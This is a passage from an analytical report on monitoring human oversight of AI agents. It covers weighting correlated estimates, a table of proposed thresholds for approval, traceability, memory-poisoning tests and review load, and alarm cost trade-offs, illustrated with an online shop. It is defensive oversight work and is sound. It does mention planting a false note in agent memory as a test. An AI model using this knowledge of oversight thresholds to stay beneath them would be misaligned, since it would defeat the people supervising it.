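An analyst should first estimate the separate shares of deployments with memory, delegation and missing approval, using the same set of deployments for each, then use the Fréchet bounds to find the possible range for the share with all three. Tool counts, waiting times and plans can then help estimate how quickly each share might change. Averaging all these figures would be meaningless because they measure different properties in different units.

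### Weighting sources that share a bias

Several of the best indicators come from Anthropic, including the auto-approve rate, the labels on API tool calls and the figures on waiting. Because they share a user base and a publisher with an interest in the results, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent indicators would be.

If *k* estimates are equally precise and the errors of each pair have a correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth this many independent estimates:

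*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent sources. Suppose five Anthropic estimates of the share of sessions without approval average 40%, and two independent sources both give 20%. A simple average of the seven is 34%, but if the Anthropic figures count as 1.2 sources, the average is 27.5%. Nobody knows the true correlation, so a simpler rule is to average each company's figures first and then weight the companies equally, which here gives about 27%. The analyst should also publish the result with each company left out in turn, so readers can see how much of the estimate depends on one company. Without Anthropic, the estimate here would be 20%.

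Sources can depend on the same company without belonging to it. In Amplifying's latest sample, the measured share of agent work was 17.8%, and Claude Code accounted for 16.9 percentage points of that. If Anthropic stopped marking Claude Code's work by default, the measured share would drop to about 1%, even if nobody changed how they worked. Stein's tool labels and Anthropic's API labels both come from Claude models, which may make the same mistakes. A news article about a study adds no evidence because it repeats the study's data.

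### A threshold for each oversight assumption

Even a good forecast of the joint share doesn't show when oversight stops working, because that depends on conditions inside each organisation. Zhu and Cai want oversight tests to measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental workload and recovery, but they find that existing studies don't establish a correct threshold for people who supervise many agents at once. The thresholds below are therefore proposals for a company such as the online shop to adjust.

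| Oversight assumption | Proposed threshold | Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person sees each action before it takes effect | More than 1% of actions that can't be reversed within a day go ahead without approval | Restore approval for that kind of action | Delays and extra work | Losses that nobody can recover |
| People can trace each action to one agent and one responsible person | In a random sample, more than 1% of actions have no responsible person whom staff can identify within a working day | Suspend delegation to the agents involved until their logs identify someone | Lost help from other companies' agents | Nobody can correct the cause or compensate those harmed |
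| Errors end with the session | In more than one of 20 tests, a planted false note still affects actions a day after someone reports it | Restore a clean copy of the memory and recheck actions that used the note | The agent loses useful information | One error spreads through many later tasks |
| There are few enough actions to review | Review load stays above one hour per hour for a week | Run fewer agents per person, or add reviewers | Idle agents or unnecessary staff | Rushed approvals or unreviewed actions |

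The threshold for review load follows from arithmetic, though an earlier warning at 0.7 would leave room for breaks and busy periods. The other thresholds are judgements. With 500 payments a day at the shop, a 1% limit on untraceable payments would still allow five a day.

The memory threshold also needs more than one round of tests, because even if all 20 tests succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

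When a company crosses a threshold, it can no longer rely on a particular kind of supervision. It can restore the condition that supervision depends on, or switch to supervision that doesn't need it. For example, a shop that deliberately lets its assistant pay small refunds without approval will cross the approval threshold at once. The shop could keep that setting if audits and drills show that it finds and stops mistaken refunds quickly enough, but it could no longer tell a regulator that a person approves every payment.

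*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention, so a company should test its responses as well as its measures. An alarm achieves little if the only person who can suspend the courier's agent is unavailable. Delegation makes this harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives whoever runs the layer that coordinates the agents responsibility for coherent oversight across the chain.

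That document also recommends letting agents earn more autonomy by proving reliable. A company that follows this advice needs a rule for relaxing controls as well as one for tightening them. The rule for relaxing should be stricter, or the controls will keep switching back and forth. The shop might cut the number of agents when review load stays above 1 for a week, and add them back only after a month below 0.7.

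### False and missed alarms

If a weekly measure has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by chance, it has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring two high readings in a row cuts that to about 11%, if the weekly errors are independent, but it also delays the alarm by a week. If the faulty note about lamps causes six wrong €40 refunds an hour, that delay costs the shop €9,600 over a 40-hour week.

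The right balance depends on the two costs. Let *F* be the cost of responding when nothing is wrong and *M* the extra loss from not responding when something is. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is genuine, responding is worthwhile when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm costs the shop €300 in staff time and missing a genuine one costs €9,600, the shop should respond to any alarm with more than a 3% chance of being genuine. In theory, it should tolerate up to about 32 false alarms for every genuine one.

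People would stop taking the alarms seriously long before that. Frequent alarms could wear people down in the same way as the frequent approval requests that *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns about. Gardhouse and colleagues add that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using agents at all. Both are reasons to keep the first response small. When an alarm goes off, the clerk could check a random sample of 50 recent refunds before anyone restores approval for every refund. If the faulty note affects a tenth of refunds, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one affected refund.

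Regulators could also start by requesting information. A jump in the number of payment tools is too weak a sign to justify restricting agents, but it could justify asking payment companies how many payments agents start and how many a person approves. Stein suggests using tool counts this way, to decide where to request interviews and usage data. Setting limits for a whole economy would require research that Stein leaves to future work, such as how concentrated agents' transfers must become before one failure can spread between companies.
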